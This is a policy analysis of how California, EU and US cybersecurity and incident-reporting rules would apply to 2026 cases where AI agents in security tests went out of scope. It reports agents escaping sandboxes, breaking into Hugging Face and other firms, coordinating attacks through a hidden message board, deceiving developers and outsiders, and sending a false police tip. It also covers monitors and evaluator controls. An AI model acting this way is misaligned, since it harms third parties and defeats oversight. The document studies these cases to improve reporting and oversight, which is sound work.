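Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services' Homeland Security Division, said at a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

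Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and before METR's finding about the logs was public. His conclusion may still be right, but the evidence for the deception element was much weaker then. The spokesperson's statement that most cybersecurity incidents are not reportable leaves open whether this one was. The office's view is also not final, since the Attorney General enforces the law and a court would decide what it means.

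Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the office applies the threshold as Snow did, the summary may cover very few incidents.

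The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, but on other grounds. The suit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, but they show that a state investigation can uncover many incidents that might never have been reported under SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

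Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, though he has an interest in defending his own bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and his office points out that he signed SB 53 a year later.

California does not seem to have changed the definition since. On 21 August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). But the legislative session ended ten days later (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*), and the two AI safety bills described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* are about auditors, not incident reports. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026)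 still said California needed to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

### Anthropic, Meta and AISI under the same test

As far as is known, Anthropic's four incidents injured nobody, so again only the deception category could apply. It fits Anthropic's case less well than OpenAI's. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to get past a barrier to reach it, and Anthropic has not said they tried to deceive the company.

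Anthropic would have a good case that it was not required to report the Mythos 5 incident. Someone could argue that the model used a deceptive technique, because its reasoning would have led a monitor to treat the environment as simulated. But a model can be wrong about where it is, or reason badly about it, without using such a technique.

This creates a strange incentive, because a developer is less likely to have to report a break-in if its sandbox was accidentally open to the internet than if its models used deception to escape a working sandbox, even though the victim may suffer the same break-in.

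Meta's case came from the same fault in the environment, and the answer is probably the same, though Meta has published too little to confirm this. The Next Web reports that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta incidents triggered SB 53.

The AISI case differs because AISI is not a frontier developer. SB 53 requires the developer to report any qualifying incident "pertaining to" its models, so if this incident had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report it for Mythos 5 and OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident almost certainly did not qualify. One of AISI's agents tried to deceive outsiders, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer.

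### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which are the most capable of the models that people can adapt to many tasks. Their providers must notify the European Commission of serious incidents without undue delay, as ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) explains, and must include the measures they propose in response. These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

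The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This test is still demanding, but it is broader than California's. The Hugging Face intrusion might count as serious harm to property. If the agents reached personal data, it might also involve a breach of data-protection duties, which exist partly to protect a fundamental right.

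The Commission's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta refused in 2025. Signatories must make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware that their model was involved. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code lists cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights as examples of cybersecurity breaches, and neither has to injure anyone to count.

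On this basis, the Hugging Face intrusion looks reportable, at least for a signatory. Herbosch (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

A separate rule requires providers of *high-risk AI systems*, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is shorter after a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. This rule would not have applied to the 2026 tests, because the Act does not classify attacking fictional companies to measure a model's ability as a high-risk use.

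### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it does not cover an incident involving an unreleased model. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that exception was written for planned trials, and it is doubtful that an agent's unplanned escape would turn a test into one.

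Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, describes a dispute over whether the rules cover testing before a model reaches the market, and reports a Commission official's view that they can. There are good reasons for that view, since the duty concerns risks from a provider's most capable models and the Code treats risk management as continuing throughout a model's life. But no court has ruled on the question, and the official's opinion does not bind the courts.

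The answer could also differ between models in the same incident. OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, and Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The argument for exclusion is much weaker once a model is on sale, even if the test is internal.

### What the Commission received

The reporting duty began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

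Before then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the incidents they disclosed in July. An official said on 31 July that they had done so "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This sounds more like a briefing than a formal report, and the official added that the Commission might need to follow up more formally.

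OpenAI did file an incident report about the German wiki, although this is one of the cases where the duty to report is most doubtful. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required the report. The agents' edits are hard to fit into the Act's list of serious results.

OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office, at least at first. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that the AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

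The difference is hard to justify by severity, since the attack on RubyGems seems more serious than what the agents did to the wiki. OpenAI may have had a legal reason for treating the cases differently, or may have been more cautious while the wiki was in the news. Either way, whether OpenAI filed a report is poor evidence of whether the law required one.

By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October the AI Office demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of the new powers. The demands could eventually lead to an official interpretation of the duty.

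The AI Office can learn in other ways about an incident that a developer does not report. Employees and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about that model's provider. But the general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a victim like RubyGems, which was not building on OpenAI's models, could not have used it to allege that OpenAI had failed to report.

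### Other countries

Few other countries seem to have a comparable duty. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the government the results of their risk management. That is closer to California's regular summaries than to a duty to report each incident. The UK's AISI has no statutory power to make developers report incidents to it.

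### What each law would have caught

The table shows the most likely answer for each operation. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition as California's, so they would probably have covered the same operations if they had been in force, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

| Operation | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception category | Probably yes |
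| OpenAI: German wiki | No | Doubtful, but OpenAI filed a report |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Probably not | Arguable; the Commission confirmed that it had no formal report |
| Anthropic: four incidents | No | Arguable, depending on severity and whether internal tests count |
| Meta | Probably not | Unclear, because the damage is not public |
| AISI | No | Doubtful; any duty would fall on Anthropic and OpenAI |

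All of these laws would cover an agent that got out of a test and caused a death, for instance by shutting down a hospital's computers. They differ most over serious events that injure nobody. If an agent stole a frontier model's weights, a signatory to the EU's Code would have five days to report it, while a developer in California might never have to.

These laws would give little help to the book wholesaler in the earlier example. The security firm whose agent copied the 400 customer records did not train the model, so it has no duty to report under the state laws or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The model's developer might not know about the incident. If someone did have to report it, the report would go to a government office, and these laws do not require that office to tell the wholesaler.

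## What do cybersecurity and data-breach rules require, and of whom?

Most cybersecurity and data-breach rules put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems an intruder entered. They usually place no duty on the organisation behind the intruder. This makes sense for ordinary crime, because nobody expects criminals to report themselves. It works less well when the intruder is an AI agent whose operator has detailed logs of what it did. Contracts for authorised security testing do put duties on the tester, but it owes them to the client that hired it.

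### The main reporting rules

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a US federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US financial markets. NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, and member states put it into their own laws. The GDPR is the EU's data-protection law. Every US state has its own breach law, so the table uses California's as an example.

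| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Organisations in 16 critical sectors that exceed a size limit or meet other criteria | A substantial cyber incident that they experience | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | 72 hours from reasonably believing that it happened |
| SEC rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | An incident affecting their systems that they judge material to investors | The public, through a filing called Form 8-K | Four business days from judging it material |
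| California's breach law | Businesses that own or license residents' personal data | Someone acquires certain unencrypted data, such as names with social security numbers | The residents, and the Attorney General if there are more than 500 of them | 30 days from discovery for residents; 15 days after that notice for the Attorney General |
| NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | A significant incident affecting their services | A national authority or response team, and sometimes customers | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month after that for a final report |
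| GDPR | The *controller*, which decides why and how to use the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data-protection authority, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | 72 hours from becoming aware for the authority; "without undue delay" for individuals |

CIRCIA is the broadest of the US rules, but nobody has to follow it yet. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), says it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Congress passed the law in 2022 and left the details to CISA, which published a draft rule in April 2024. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives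 early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

The final rule may be narrower than the draft. At CISA's public meetings on the rule in June, many participants asked for a tighter definition of who must report. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that the agency kept asking for specific wording but did not commit to any changes.

CISA is unlikely to move the duty to report to someone else, because the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* puts it on a covered entity that "experiences" an incident. CISA's draft rule gives the example of a cloud company whose compromised service lets an intruder into a customer's systems, and says that the duty falls "solely on the covered entity that the incident impacts". The cloud company has to report only if it is also a covered entity and suffers a substantial impact itself. CISA was thinking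 of companies that fail to keep an intruder out, but the wording leads to the same result for companies that supply an AI that intrudes.

The SEC's definition covers unauthorised events conducted *through* a company's systems as well as on them, but only if they endanger those systems or the information on them. Agents attacking a stranger from their developer's servers could meet the first condition without meeting the second. The rule still applies, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms, but it may not last. The SEC took comments in 2025 on a joint petition to rescind it, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a wider effort by the agency to cut disclosure requirements.

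The GDPR and California's law require one organisation to warn another in limited cases. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data on a controller's behalf must tell the controller about a breach. California requires a business that holds someone else's data to tell the owner of a breach. Both duties cover only data that the company was already handling for the other organisation. The security firm in the bookshop example had no such arrangement with the wholesaler, so neither law would require it to warn the wholesaler.

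The EU may relax the GDPR's breach-reporting rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports to data-protection authorities only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The table gives the rule's original terms.

### What Hugging Face might have owed

Neither federal rule in the table required Hugging Face to report the July intrusion, because CIRCIA was not in force and Hugging Face had no publicly traded shares. The company could have reported it to CISA voluntarily.

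If CIRCIA had been in force, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the incident. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the company is probably too big for the small-business exemption, since the draft rule's revenue limits go no higher than $47 million. CISA's examples of incidents likely to qualify include the theft of sensitive data, and the agents had downloaded private code.

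OpenAI's good intentions would not have exempted the incident from CIRCIA. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But CIRCIA excludes incidents caused in good faith only if they were in response to a specific request by the system's owner or operator. CISA adds that the permission must come first, so Hugging Face could not have used the exclusion by forgiving OpenAI afterwards.

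The GDPR is the rule most likely to have applied. Hugging Face has many European users, and personal data can be as little as a name or an email address. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether customer or partner data was affected, and promised to contact affected parties "as required". If those datasets contained personal data and there was a real risk to the people concerned, Hugging Face would have had to report the breach to a data-protection authority.

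California's law is less likely to require a notice, because it covers a much shorter list of data. NIS2 might apply if Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider in the EU, but the intrusion would also have to be serious enough, and the public facts don't show whether it was.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired between about 16 and 18 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, so any report that Hugging Face filed on time would have described an unknown AI agent. CIRCIA would have required Hugging Face to update its report when substantial new information emerged, and the contents it lists for reports include identifying information about whoever seems to be responsible. CISA would have learned of OpenAI's role through that required update, and only if OpenAI had first told Hugging Face.

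Hugging Face also had reason to want facts from OpenAI, because a GDPR report has to describe the kinds of data involved and, where possible, roughly how many people they concern. The Record pointed out that OpenAI did not say in its public statement of 21 July what data its agents had accessed or how long they had access. The two companies were investigating together, and OpenAI may well have told Hugging Face more in private, but none of the five rules clearly required it to.

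### What OpenAI might have owed

As the source of the intrusion, OpenAI had no clear duty to report it under any of these rules, because it did not own the breached systems and was not the controller of the data on them. A European regulator might argue that OpenAI became a controller once its agents had copied personal data onto its servers. OpenAI could then be obliged to delete the data or to tell the people concerned that it had their data. But treating OpenAI as having suffered the breach at Hugging Face would be a strained reading of the GDPR.

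If CIRCIA had been in force, OpenAI might have had to report two incidents on its own systems. Its agents had taken control of one of its servers by 5 July, and they broke into its cloud infrastructure around 19 July.

The first of these is more interesting because a deadline running from 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued that the incident was too small to require reporting. CISA lists the short-term loss of a business system as unlikely to qualify, although losing administrator-level control of a server is more serious than an outage. A report might not have changed much, because the OpenAI leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board and so could not have told CISA about it.

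OpenAI could also have relied on the exclusion for tests that an owner requests, because it had set up the evaluation itself. CISA says that a properly authorised penetration test remains excluded even if it accidentally causes real damage. But OpenAI had asked its agents to attack the targets in the exercise, not the infrastructure running it. CISA's other example is a contractor who makes a mistake while "acting within the parameters of a contract". I think this favours reading the exclusion as covering only actions within the agreed scope, but CISA does not say so in the draft.

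The exclusion can also leave damage to outsiders unreported. In another of CISA's examples, a cloud provider authorises a penetration test on its own systems, and the test accidentally disables software its customers depend on. Neither the provider nor the customers would have to report. The same could be true if an AI agent caused the damage during a test the provider had authorised.

The SEC rule did not apply to OpenAI in July because the company was not publicly listed. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public but had not decided when. If OpenAI had been listed, it might have had to disclose the attack on its own infrastructure if it judged that attack material. The attack on Hugging Face would not by itself have required disclosure. Meta is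 listed, but its model's intrusion into another company would require a filing only if it also endangered Meta's own systems and mattered to Meta's investors.

### When the victim does not know

All five rules depend on what the victim knows, so a victim that is unaware of an incident has not yet missed a deadline. The GDPR's deadline starts when the controller becomes aware of a breach, CIRCIA's when the organisation reasonably believes an incident has happened, and California's when the business discovers the breach or hears about it from someone else.

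Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them in July. At one company, Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk. If a breach law entitled those users to a warning, the company had to send it, but it could not do so until it learned of the breach. These rules did not clearly require Anthropic to tell the company, so the users' legal protection depended on Anthropic choosing to do so.

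Companies can try to close this gap by contract. Fein and colleagues advise organisations to require their suppliers to tell them promptly about incidents that might trigger a CIRCIA report. This is good advice for dealing with suppliers, but a company cannot sign such a contract with every AI developer whose agents might access its servers.

### What authorised testers must do

Penetration testers work under rules that apply to the party breaking in, such as the test plan that NIST recommends. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for handling payment cards, advises testers who come across real card data to tell the client immediately and keep a detailed record of what they accessed and how.

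The client may need the record to meet reporting duties of its own. The record also protects the tester, who can use it to show which damage the test caused and which was already there. Keeping such a record should be easier for an AI operator than for a human tester, since the operator's systems can log every command automatically. But an operator that deletes an agent's sandbox as soon as a run ends might destroy the best evidence of where the agent went.

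Banks use a more demanding test, in which hired testers imitate real criminals on live systems without most of the bank's staff knowing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain financial firms to do this at least every three years. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and can suspend it if it threatens to cause damage. The testers report to this team regularly, and a public authority follows the test.

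Two of the Act's requirements would suit AI evaluations particularly well. Firms must control the risks to their counterparties and the wider financial sector as well as to themselves, and outside testers must have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Third parties still have no automatic right to be told about a mistake, but the firm has considered the risks to them before the test begins, and the insurance may pay for the damage.

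*Bug bounties* are looser arrangements in which a company lets anyone look for flaws in its systems under published terms, and pays for useful findings. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* gives similar permission, usually without payment. Under CISA's model policy, which CISA quotes in the CIRCIA draft, researchers may go only as far as they need to confirm that a flaw exists. They must not take data or "use the exploit to pivot to other systems". If they come across sensitive data, they must stop testing, notify the agency immediately and not share the data with anyone else. If the flaw is in a supplier's system, they should report it to the supplier.

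That last instruction comes closest of these rules to what the wholesaler needed, because it directs the tester to the system's owner instead of back to the client. But it covers only flaws, so a researcher who reported a flaw without mentioning 400 copied customer records would have fully complied with it.

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, objects in *Report Smarter, Not Harder* that CIRCIA's exclusion would not cover researchers who find flaws without an invitation, and warns that companies will be less willing to work with them if their findings can trigger a report. This concern is fair when a person finds a flaw and stops. But if CISA excluded everything done in good faith, the exclusion might also cover an agent that broke into a stranger's servers during a test, and then the victim would not have to report the break-in either. Any wider exclusion should depend on what the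 researcher or agent did, not only on what the operator intended.

### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Besides the written limits on targets, actions and networks described earlier, the practices include using a sandbox with no internet access by default and checking its configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also asked evaluators to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Finally, it asked them to confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way and may go outside the permitted scope.

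During the test, an automated monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Evaluators must give the monitor the scope of the exercise so that it can recognise a violation. If one occurs, the monitor should "flag this to a human and end the exercise".

That last rule would have helped OpenAI in June, when on-call staff received an alert two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face but let the run continue. A firm rule would have ended the run even if nobody recognised how serious the problem was. It might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI also resumed its evaluations after the July server failure, but someone would at least have had to decide whether to restart.

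The practices are much weaker on what happens next. They do not specify how long the evaluator must keep its logs, how soon it must tell Anthropic, or who must notify the owner of any system the model has entered. These omissions are surprising because Anthropic had just spent several days trying to reach three such owners. The practices also cover only evaluators. Anthropic says it is developing similar ones for partners that use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, whose work may well be riskier than an exercise with fictional targets.

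### How far contracts could serve as a model

Penetration testers' rules contain most of what a reporting duty for AI operators would need. They require the tester to stop, keep records and call a named person, and the tester and client agree to them in advance. An AI operator could adopt these rules for its own tests immediately.

The wholesaler usually cannot enforce the contract between the bookshop and the security firm because it never signed it, and a confidentiality clause in that contract might discourage the firm from telling the wholesaler what happened. The bookshop and the firm could partly fix this by promising to notify any outsider whose system the agent enters and giving that outsider a right to enforce the promise. English law has allowed this since 1999, and US courts often enforce promises that a contract clearly makes for an outsider's benefit. Even then, if nobody notified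 the wholesaler, it would have to learn of the intrusion some other way before it could enforce the promise.

Some tests involve no contract. OpenAI itself ran the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, so it had no client to notify and no outside evaluator to bind by contract. A company can write the same rules into an internal policy, but it can also waive them when a run is going well or a deadline is close.

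Operators sometimes have a contract with the organisation their agents enter, through its terms of service. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and AISI's agents violated GitHub's terms. Such platforms could require users to tell them promptly when an agent breaks the rules, which would give the victim its own claim against the operator. This would not help a company like the one whose user data Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded, because as far as is known it had no contract with Anthropic.

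## What should trigger a report?

Unauthorised access to someone else's system is probably the easiest trigger to apply, because an operator can usually tell from its own logs whether an agent got in. But a rule limited to such access would not have covered the message board and the server takeover that OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion. Lawmakers could instead require a report when harm passes a threshold, when an agent breaches its operator's own limits, or when an event should change what outsiders believe about the risk. A lower reporting threshold gives earlier warnings but also produces more reports of events that turn out not to matter.

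### Harm and access

A harm threshold keeps reports rare. The three state laws mostly use one, set so high that none of the operations described earlier clearly reached it. Arnold and Llerena object that if a law requires reports only after deaths or massive damage, the government will learn little it doesn't already know. That is slightly too strong, since a hospital's computers could fail without anyone outside realising that an AI agent was responsible. But they are right to object to the timing, because a report made after the harm can't help prevent it.

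Under an access trigger, the operator must report any case where an agent enters a system without the owner's consent, however little damage it does. Reading one file would be enough. It is hard to decide what counts as access, though. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anyone can fill in that form, so the model arguably never gained unauthorised access.

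### The operator's own limits

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, contains the fullest version of a trigger based on the operator's limits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies", controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The incident counts whether or not it affects an outsider. An event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one is a near miss.

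Without the word "implicit", an operator could avoid reports by writing down very few rules. For example, AISI never told its agents to leave real people alone, so the agents broke no explicit limit when they tried to deceive some. But including implicit limits means that operators and regulators will sometimes disagree about what the limits were.

"Uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an adversary directed the agent to do. For example, it would exclude an attack on a company by an agent following instructions that an outsider had hidden in a web page. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this definition depends on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That is sensible for studying how models behave, but the company suffers the same attack either way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the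 victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. A reporting law could avoid the problem by making access to a third party a separate trigger.

Very broad instructions can also make it unclear whether a model exceeded its authority. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that on 18 July the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. An operator could argue that the model did what it was told, but few people would want that argument to decide whether the police are told.

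### New evidence about the risk

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risk. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too.

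This differs from California's deception category, which has three elements that must all apply. Suppose, for illustration, that each element has a 60% chance of applying in the view of a developer's lawyers, and that the three are independent. The chance that all of them apply is 0.6³, or about 22%. If any one were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Whether a statute joins its conditions with "and" or "or" can therefore greatly change the chance that an incident qualifies.

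Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event indicates greater risk, until they have the details. A report is supposed to supply those details, so requiring proof before anyone has to file one makes little sense.

The weakness of their approach is that the developer has to predict what would surprise other people, and it could always say that it had expected its agents to try something like this. What counts as surprising also changes over time. The public learned a lot from the first escape from a sandbox but may learn very little from the fiftieth. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have a narrow power to revise the list of reportable events. Some list of this kind seems essential, because a developer with only the general principle to apply has an obvious reason to decide that nothing new has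 happened.

A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 25 June would require AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities even if no incident had occurred, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer might have to report that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, even if the model had never left its sandbox. The Next Web's *Hugging Face's CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* describes a June bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, possibly the same one, that would require companies to report breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days.

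### What Hugging Face and OpenAI asked for

In a television interview on 2 August, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue called for "mandatory disclosures" of cyberattacks by agents (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He wants everyone to be able to see what the engineers asked for and what the agents did, and to learn from the attacks. He did not say whether failed attacks would count, but his aim would favour including them, since they can teach other companies just as much.

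On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

The word "could" makes this definition fairly broad, because an attack need not succeed. But both conditions have to apply, and both concern third parties. An agent that deleted a company's records without being able to read them might not qualify. The agents that took control of OpenAI's own server in early July would not qualify either. OpenAI's wording would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face but not the warnings its staff had seen inside the company.

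OpenAI also asked for monitoring, which is different from reporting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presents the request as going beyond the reporting that the law already requires. In one respect monitoring would do less, because a developer could detect one of these events and still have no duty to report it unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident. Nathan Calvin, who has tracked how OpenAI dealt with the bill, still welcomed the request. According to The Next Web, he thinks the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

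Compulsory reporting has support in Washington, but its supporters have given less detail about what should trigger a report. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that ten House members from both parties wrote on 15 September that the country cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the leaders of the White House's AI task force said in October that notification "is not optional". They were reacting to Anthropic's disclosures that month, which included the visa forms. Anthropic described the incidents as having "minimal real-world impact", so a harm threshold would have excluded incidents that senior officials clearly wanted to know about.

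### Five test cases

The table applies each trigger to a simplified case. All five resemble something that happened in 2026.

| Case | Harm above a threshold | Access to a third party | Breach of the operator's limits | New evidence about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outside company's systems | Only if the damage is large | Yes | Yes, if implicit limits count | Yes, until such cases become familiar |
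| An agent scans outside systems but enters none | No | No | Depends on the limits | Sometimes |
| An agent escapes its sandbox but stays inside the operator's network | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A human blocks an agent's attack | No | No | Yes, if implicit limits count | Yes |
| A misconfiguration exposes the internet, but no agent uses it | No | No | No, though it may be a near miss | Only if the fault is widespread |

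A scan checks which systems respond and what they appear to be running. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company. If it had stopped after the scan, contacting every target's owner would have achieved little, because their systems probably receive scans every day. A single report to the government would have been more useful, because it would have revealed that an agent had reached thousands of real systems while its developer believed it was offline.

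The best argument for a trigger based on the operator's limits is that agents took over OpenAI's own server about a week before the attack on Hugging Face. No outsider had been harmed at that point, so neither a harm threshold nor an access trigger would have required a report. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says in its newsletter that the agents' message-passing seems to have begun when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed, and the model tried to ask others for it. The outside review cited by MeriTalk found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

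A rule that requires a report only when an agent gains access would not cover the blocked attack in AISI's test, even though the agent had invented several people to press the software maintainer into accepting its code. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Individual reports are hardest to justify for unused misconfigurations, because engineers make configuration mistakes constantly and a government office has no use for a report on each one. But a fault can affect several developers if they share a contractor, as Anthropic and Meta did, so it would make sense to ask whether anyone else uses the same setup before dismissing an unused fault.

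### How many reports there would be

Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122, or about 8%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the difference is very weak evidence of which organisation tests more safely.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI has not described any agent breaking into an organisation's systems, so its count might be zero by Anthropic's measure.

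The tests also differed. Anthropic's total covers runs from across its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI's 122 runs all came from one evaluation and had open internet access. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within its scope. AISI also examined this evaluation because of an alert, and an evaluation chosen because something went wrong will usually overstate the rate in ordinary testing. AISI is now auditing its earlier evaluations, which could give a fairer figure.

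Out-of-scope behavior also varied by model, occurring in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%).

Even Anthropic's rate is uncertain, despite the large number of runs behind it. If the runs were independent, six cases would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. But four of the six hit the same company, so the runs were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

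A developer that makes 100,000 runs a year could expect about four with unauthorised access at Anthropic's rate, and about 8,200 with an out-of-scope action at AISI's rate. But nobody is likely to run AISI's evaluation on that scale. An institute that repeated it every month would make 1,464 runs a year and could expect about 120 with out-of-scope actions.

There would be far fewer reports, because one report can cover several runs. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, and AISI described all ten of its runs in one incident report. On that basis, the developer would file about two reports a year and the institute 12.

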